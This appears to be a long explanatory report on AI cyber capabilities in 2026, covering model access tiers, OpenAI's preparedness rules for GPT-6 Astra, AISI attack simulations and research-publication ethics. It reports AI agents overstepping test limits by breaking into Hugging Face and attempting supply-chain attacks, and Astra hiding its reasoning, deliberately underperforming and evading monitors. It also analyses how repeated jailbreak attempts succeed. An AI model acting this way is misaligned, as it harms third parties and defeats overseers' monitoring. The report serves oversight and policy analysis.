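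Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious because no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. That score is reasonable because defenders have the scanners too. Lowering a score is less reasonable if the baseline has moved only because attackers have gotten better models, since the scale could then hide a gradual rise in risk, as comparisons between competing models can.

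### Voluntary review or licensing?

Ten days before the export controls, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the National Security Agency would run classified tests of what the models can do.

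Trump had rejected an earlier draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it. That version gave the government 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A developer that followed the final order would have to show a model to the government before giving it to other trusted partners, such as a group like Glasswing, which would delay the defenders' head start by up to a month.

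None of this is formally a licensing system, and the order expressly avoids creating one. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one without a law from Congress, because the courts would have blocked it.

Critics reply that developers have learned what may happen if they don't cooperate. Four days after the Fable 5 shutdown, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the shutdown might preview how the new policy would work. On 26 June, the day the government allowed Mythos 5 back for some users, OpenAI confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would at first go only to organisations the federal government had vetted. OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Within a month of the order, the government had influenced who could use the newest models of two leading American developers.

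The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders still could not find out in October, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety testing because Britain's AISI had examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

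The government may have good reasons for some of the secrecy. Developers who knew the exact tests could train their models to look safe on them, and the tests might reveal what the NSA knows about hacking. But those reasons don't explain why the rules on which models are covered should be secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that a rule based on the amount of computation used in training would be easy to evade, since later training can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework has this weakness.

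"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened with closed American models that summer. Developers sought the government's agreement before release, and one that lost it had to withdraw its product. In one respect developers were worse off than under a real licensing law, which would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal. The description does not fit open models, which the framework leaves out. As Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out, the framework relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, which Chinese companies would have little reason to offer. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a few weeks after the administration finished its framework for reviewing models of similar ability.

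### Access in November 2026

Anthropic has kept the two names. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how, in August, the company opened Mythos 5, the restricted version, to more defenders and set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. In October, it replaced case-by-case invitations with an application process.

The process has three levels. Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Glasswing's members are moving to Specialized Access. Anthropic tries to answer applications within seven business days. It considers who the applicant is, what the work is for and how well the applicant protects its own systems, and takes more care with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.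 Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new organisation that applies for Specialized Access, so officials now help choose the users as well as examine the models.

The current versions date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they too are one model, with Fable 5.2 open to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in security or biomedical research. When the hacking classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, as it did in June.

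Anthropic's newer models may be too good at hacking to serve as substitutes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks when its safeguards were off. Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted model, scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2, the current one, scored 76.3%. Anthropic's everyday model thus already had hacking ability that the company had recently reserved for vetted users, though classifiers limited access to it. Fable 5.2 costs about a third of what Glasswing's members were to pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out.

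## GPT-6 Astra: released at OpenAI's highest cyber risk level

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although none of its own rules required it to. OpenAI did have a rule about hacking, and on 7 August 2026 it announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the rule's highest risk level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model to the public two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

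### How the risk levels work

The rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy that covers three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A typical ransomware attack does far less harm than that. For hacking, the policy has two levels:

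| Level | What the model can do | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company |
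| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal | Safeguards that reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release | Safeguards even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, and a halt to further development until it has specified what standard they must meet |

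OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. For each automatic test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a given risk level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask experts to investigate further before it decides which level the model has reached. The group then assesses the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision without needing approval from anyone outside the company, and a committee of the board oversees that decision.

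For biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. The hacking levels are defined without reference to novices or a fixed baseline, so a model could arguably help many beginners write ordinary ransomware and stay below High.

OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make it less likely that developers will keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

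### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI was already tightening its security when it began to worry about Astra's rating. Earlier that summer, Hugging Face had found and contained an AI agent that had broken into its systems. OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible. It had been testing several of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and had reduced their refusals for the tests. The agents went beyond the exercises and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

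Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

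Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models behind the summer's break-ins during tests mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. But the incidents showed that someone who means no harm can start an attack by giving a capable agent a hard task and too much access.

### What OpenAI paused

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then gradually resumed this work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

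The possible Critical rating led to further pauses. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was stopping any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

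OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the new monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. If those systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

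OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But the incident was evidently a major reason for the two-week pause, because OpenAI later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure.

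It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its own rule. The policy calls for halting further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate standards, but OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that the security requirements it introduced in August were the standards the policy called for. Both arguments are reasonable, but they also show how weak the rule is, since OpenAI can end a halt by writing a standard and deciding that the standard has been met.

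In April 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might be at that level, it still described a revision as future work. Outsiders therefore had less to check the decision against than if OpenAI had published its Critical standard in advance.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser test on which Mythos Preview had scored 57%. This score is hard to interpret because Astra might have seen some of the flaws or their solutions in its training data.

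OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. On these, Astra got the browser engine to run an attacker's code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. The zero-days are better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

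Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. It escaped the browser's sandbox, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Mythos Preview had found no new way out of an up-to-date sandbox, though the two companies ran different tests.

One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, as the first part of the Critical definition requires. Tests by Irregular also suggest that Astra still had limits. On challenges involving unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol except at the highest difficulty:

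| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's average success rate on Irregular's simulated attacks rose to 59%, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI may therefore have rated Astra slightly too high. Doing so uses more of the company's time and computing power, but it is better than rating the model too low, which could leave dangerous abilities without enough protection. AISI later provided stronger evidence for the other part of the definition, which concerns whole attacks on well-defended targets.

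### Who got what at launch

OpenAI gave the public only some of the abilities it had measured. At launch, Astra would do defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its Daybreak programme for security professionals. The published ExploitBench results show what Astra could do with Daybreak Blue access.

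OpenAI had already tried this approach with an earlier model. On 10 August it expanded Daybreak and offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining that the leading models refused too much of their work. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is similar.

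OpenAI enforces the difference with several safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to check for any it doesn't refuse. Other systems look for signs of abuse across a user's conversations, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI expected these measures to interfere with more legitimate work at first than it wanted in the long run.

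### What the 8.5% means

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra didn't refuse was about a fifth of Sol's.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI runs such tests. Other AI models write prompts meant to trick earlier GPT models into giving harmful help, and OpenAI then tries those prompts on the new model without its classifiers or other outside protections. Earlier models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to defeat them, so the comparison overstates Astra's improvement. To check that Astra had not merely learned in training to recognise the prompts, OpenAI took half of them from an attacking model it had not used to train Astra.

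The public service probably helps with fewer than 8.5% of malicious requests. Most are probably less deceptive than these, and the classifiers should catch some of the ones that Astra answers. If they caught nine out of ten, only 0.85% of requests like these would get through.

An attacker's overall chance of success could still be much higher than 8.5%, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. Even at 0.85% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 57%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Repeated attempts can still help an attacker, so OpenAI also needs to notice them and close accounts. In a separate OpenAI test, attackers changed their approach after each answer, and a single harmful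 answer counted as a failure for the model. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

A successful attack takes much more than one harmful answer. Suppose an attack needs five forbidden answers, and the attacker gets one attempt at each, with an 8.5% chance of success. If the chances were independent, all five attempts would succeed about four times in a million. If any trick that worked on one request worked on all of them, the chance would remain 8.5%. The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how often a successful trick works on other requests. This is why developers worry so much about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any request.

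### Whether Astra stays within its instructions

Refusals protect against misuse by users, but the Hugging Face incident involved the models' own behaviour. OpenAI therefore took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach. A model that attacked the equipment would be cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of the tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra never tried, even though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned tasks.

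The result is encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledges that it covers only two planted targets in one unusual kind of exercise. In September, however, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, and can spread malware to everyone who installs it. Both findings could be true, since a model can learn to leave test equipment alone and still overstep in another setting. But they make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" without qualification.

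Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught by the monitors, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

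This weakens one of OpenAI's main protections, because the monitoring system relies partly on reading the model's reasoning. In 2024, OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users partly to keep it useful for monitoring. The company points out that Astra evaded monitors mainly when instructed to and broke security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But evidence about how often a model misbehaves is less reliable if the model is better at concealing its reasons, and OpenAI concluded that it needed methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

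### AISI's test of 1 December

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months building the simulation with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC had helped review its defences. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the simulation to last much longer.

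GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Twelve runs are too few for AISI to be sure that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would be unlikely to succeed 12 times in a row.

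These results followed rapid progress on AISI's easier ranges. AISI says that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second. A later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

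| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
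| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

On Zero Energy, which has no planted route in, the models went beyond known methods by guessing how the defences worked, running experiments to check their guesses, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Good reasoning should matter most in this kind of work, though the test can't separate its effect from those of the models' other improvements.

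In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the conditions that limit what the test shows. Automatic security software protected the computers, but neither people nor AI systems responded to alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

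The lack of defenders on Zero Energy may matter most. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours would stay hidden about 1% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours about 20% of the time, and the fastest run more than half the time. So GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed might help an attacker much more on a network with defenders than it did on Zero Energy, as long as working faster did not make the attack more noticeable.

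Real networks could also be easier to attack in some ways. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive, no forgotten old computers and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI thinks that better agent software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test measured the models' own ability and not uplift, which is how much they would help a person.

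### Why the public cannot simply repeat it

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that both models ran without their cyber safeguards. A customer who asked the ordinary service to break into a company would have to keep getting past the model's refusals and the classifiers for hours. OpenAI could also stop the agent or close the account partway through. Someone who avoided all of these safeguards might get close to AISI's result, but the test does not measure how likely that is.

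Tests without safeguards are still useful because they show how much depends on the safeguards. They also show roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights, or an attacker with a future open model of similar ability. The median cost of $168 per attempt would hardly limit such an attacker, who could make about 60 for $10,000.

The NCSC responded to the test in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in AI changes the risk for every organisation. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks did not necessarily involve models like Astra. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and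 the NCSC found that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

Attackers could use open models instead, so the timing doesn't show that Astra's release caused the rise. But illegal resellers are a problem for any developer that relies on watching accounts, because the developer may not know who is sending requests through a reseller, and a banned customer can buy access again.

### Was OpenAI right to release it?

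OpenAI argues that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it, and that people should benefit from a more capable model. The company can still change the safeguards or withdraw the service, which it can't do with gpt-oss because it published that model's weights. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't rely on the claim that competitors were taking similar risks.

OpenAI also argues that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do. This argument supports Daybreak better than it supports the public release, because the most useful security functions were not available to the public. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. For example, a mistake by an attacker's agent may only waste an attempt, while a mistake by a hospital's defensive agent could shut down systems that patients depend on.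 Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but they protect only the organisations that install them.

The public release therefore has to be justified mainly by Astra's value for ordinary work. OpenAI's case is fairly good on misuse by customers, because it restricted the dangerous functions, tested the refusals against attempts to defeat them, and added other protections. Its case is weaker on harm that the model causes on its own, because AISI's simulations conflict with OpenAI's reassuring results and the monitors have become easier to evade. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough in both cases, and it had the most to gain from the release.

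In August Dan Shipper, the head of the company Every, told Axios that researchers at the AI laboratories were worried because agents had been breaking out of tests for longer, and more widely, than they had first thought. His account was second-hand. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

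Those doubts concern models that the companies haven't released, so they don't show that releasing Astra was a mistake. "Many" employees could also be a small share of the staff. But employees can see test results that outsiders can't, and their views matter more when the policy leaves so much to the company's judgement. Under the framework, they can ask for a summary of a model's results and report suspected breaches, but the leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

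In response to the report, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, since one of the models that carried it out had never been released.

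## What researchers publish, restrict or leave out

Researchers can't withdraw a method, a dataset or a newly discovered attack after publishing it, the way Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 after its release. They therefore have to judge in advance whether attackers or defenders will get more use out of what they publish.

### How quickly a defence can follow

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this depends largely on how easily defenders can respond. When someone reveals a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

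Suppose attackers need 100 days to turn a published paper into a working attack. If defenders can protect everyone in 60 days, publication does no harm. If protection takes two years, attackers have 630 days to use the attack. Publication may be worthwhile even then, because attackers might soon have made the discovery themselves, or defenders might not start work until they hear of the danger.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Who these people are depends on what the researchers release. A scientific idea is most useful to experts who could almost have had it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't afford the training. Even a beginner may be able to use a finished exploit. Researchers can stop novices from using their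 work for a while by publishing the idea without the code, but someone else may write the code.

In computer security, researchers usually publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker. Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 had borrowed from this practice, and OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI researchers should copy the security practice, because many misuses of AI exploit the way people deal with each other. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, but they didn't weigh this harm against the other benefits of open science, which might be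 larger.

Experience from computer security applies directly to exploits, because the software's maker can fix the flaw they use. Malware that victims open themselves relies on misplaced trust, which is much harder to fix. A training method that makes models better at programming can't be patched at all, since it helps with malicious and harmless code alike.

### The case for openness

Supporters of openness reply that secrecy protects people less than it seems to, and that nobody can check or fix what they don't know about. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because they thought malicious groups could easily build their own and defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version to show that OpenAI's partial secrecy was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness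 also lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on.

This reply is most convincing when studying an attack leads to a defence that lasts. Grover could help detect fake articles as well as write them. But its developers found that the articles their detector missed were harder to catch later unless they retrained it on many of them. An attacker with the detector could discard the articles it caught and publish the rest.

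Researchers also defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each team could use the next one as an excuse. They also reject the argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print. This second rejection is harder to justify, because withholding something that any attacker can look up protects nobody, and publishing it would be nearly harmless under the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues. But Shevlane and Dafoe's stricter rule does guard against many small additions that together make a large difference.

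### Six recommendations for publishing responsibly

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) turns these concerns into practical advice. The organisation, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what is new in their work, what harm could follow from it and how much computing power they used.
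2. They should make discussion of harmful consequences a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a project is still easy to change.
4. Leaders should commend people who point out risks.
5. Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers to judge how well authors have considered the consequences.
6. They should set up a separate review for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full.

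The figure for computing power helps others estimate what a malicious group would need to train a similar model. Authors should discuss harm in proportion to what their work adds. They might only need to cite someone else's analysis for a small improvement, but they should write their own for a breakthrough.

The separate review is meant to encourage authors to disclose serious risks, which they would learn to leave out if editors rejected papers for describing them. A panel from several disciplines would judge the danger independently and could ask authors to remove details, publish in stages or give their code only to vetted people.

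The Partnership on AI recognises that a frank discussion of misuse could give attackers a "roadmap". It suggests that authors show reviewers the full discussion and cut parts of it before publication. It also warns that researchers who fill in every required section may wrongly believe they have thought of everything.

### What papers on code and reasoning say

OpenAI's Codex paper and DeepMind's AlphaCode paper mention malicious code, but DeepSeek's 2025 ethics statement for R1 doesn't. All three companies published their methods, but OpenAI and DeepMind withheld their models' weights, and DeepSeek withheld its training data and much of its code.

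The AlphaCode warning partly follows the Partnership on AI's advice, since it cites earlier work on the danger instead of repeating that work. But AlphaCode was a large improvement on earlier systems, so under the same advice DeepMind should have added more analysis of its own. DeepSeek's warning that better reasoning makes harmful plans more workable should apply at least as much to malicious code.

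Useful warnings about general methods are hard to write. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a new version of gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a model's weights. Such a method could have more consequences than anyone could list. A method for training models to reason is closer to practical use, but novices benefit only when a laboratory uses it and releases a model. For malware, publishing weights therefore matters much more than publishing a method.

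Outsiders also struggle to tell whether researchers withheld something for safety. The Partnership on AI noted that companies may have good safety reasons for withholding data or code but may also want to protect valuable technology. OpenAI had both kinds of reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought.

### Requests for malware and samples of it

Two teams that published security data in 2026 made opposite decisions about access. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) combines eight public test sets into 6,675 requests that other researchers can use to measure how often coding models refuse to write malware. Five AI models voted on whether each request asked for a working program or for information. They labelled 4,748 as asking for programs and 1,923 as asking for information, and left four undecided.

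Young and Moody think existing tests should separate requests for malware from requests for information, because a request for malware may produce a program that is ready to run, while someone still has to act on information. They didn't ask any model to carry out the requests, so the project produced no new malware.

Anyone who wants the collection must apply for access. Young and Moody's licence forbids using it to train a model whose main purpose is writing malware, except in approved safety research. They approve users manually, a step they added to help enforce these terms.

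Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, tested whether language models could recognise malware from reconstructions of its source code. They compiled 50 malicious and 50 harmless programs into the form that computers run, then used two decompilers, tools that reconstruct approximate source code from a compiled program. Four of the five models did better with both reconstructions than with either one alone, mainly because they missed less malware.

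Efe and Raina share the reconstructed code and their evaluation software for research. All but one of the malicious programs came from a public collection of real malware, and the other was a simple keylogger based on a well-known technique. The researchers concluded that sharing the reconstructions gave attackers no new abilities, and that letting others repeat the experiment was worth the small remaining risk. They never ran the malware, and they advise others to use the material only in controlled settings.

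The team that had only requests was more cautious than the team that had reconstructed malware. Attackers could already find most of what is in either set, but the two sets could be misused in different ways. A large, sorted collection of requests contains no answers, but it might help someone train a model to comply with them, and that model could then write new malware. The reconstructions are imperfect copies of old malware. Efe and Raina acknowledge a different risk, that attackers could try to design malware that language models misclassify as harmless.

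Manual approval probably deters casual misuse more than determined attackers, who could gather most of the same requests from the original test sets. It also slows legitimate research. Young and Moody had to leave two other test sets out of their collection because they were still waiting for access.

### Coordinated disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product often use coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish the details. One of the students who rebuilt GPT-2 told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay was often only about a month. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it.

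Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a similar process for an attack on HAWK that an Anthropic researcher developed with Mythos Preview. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a program, and is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. When it published the results on 28 July, it also posted the attack to a public mailing list run by NIST, the US standards agency. Publication put nobody at immediate risk because the attack affected no system in production.

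Weaknesses in widely used encryption are harder to handle. Products from many companies may depend on the same mathematics, so researchers can't warn one company and wait for a fix.

### The four lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on how hard it is to solve the mathematical problems that some encryption depends on. An unreleased Claude model found the results. The papers contain no malware and no way to break into a computer.

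Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It works as long as nobody can solve a particular math problem in a reasonable time. Quantum computers, which calculate using the physics of very small particles, could one day solve the problems behind much of today's encryption. NIST has therefore chosen replacements, called post-quantum cryptography.

Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them is roughly like finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy on squared paper but extremely hard in so many dimensions. Both standards use lattices with extra structure, which makes them more efficient but may help attackers.

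One of Anthropic's papers describes how a quantum computer could exploit the extra structure in some lattice encryption. The other three support the security of lattice encryption, especially the kind without that structure.

If a lattice consists of a fixed number of blocks, each of size n, the attack takes roughly this many steps, where c is a constant:

n^(c × log₂ n) = 2^(c × (log₂ n)²)

Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent on the right by about 27%, from 64c to 81c. In an exponential attack, doubling n would double the exponent. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

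For extra security, ML-KEM and ML-DSA add more blocks instead of using larger ones, keeping n at 256. This also increases the computation the new attack needs. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking even the weakest versions of both standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a 302-digit number) quantum operations. Older attacks would need much less computation but are still far beyond practical reach.

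### Who checked the results, and why Anthropic published them

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, released its assessment the same day as the papers. The group expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but didn't know whether they could ever make it practical. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level they could support and combine methods based on different mathematics.

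On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster.

Anthropic published the papers so that outside researchers could check the work, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The company included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Publication was also a response to two weeks of rumours. These included false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older and widely used encryption method, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

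Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning strongly supported publication, because attackers couldn't use the result and cryptographers could look for improvements and alternatives before anyone had a quantum computer large enough to threaten these systems.

### A discovery that the companies kept secret

Anthropic made a different decision about another discovery. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

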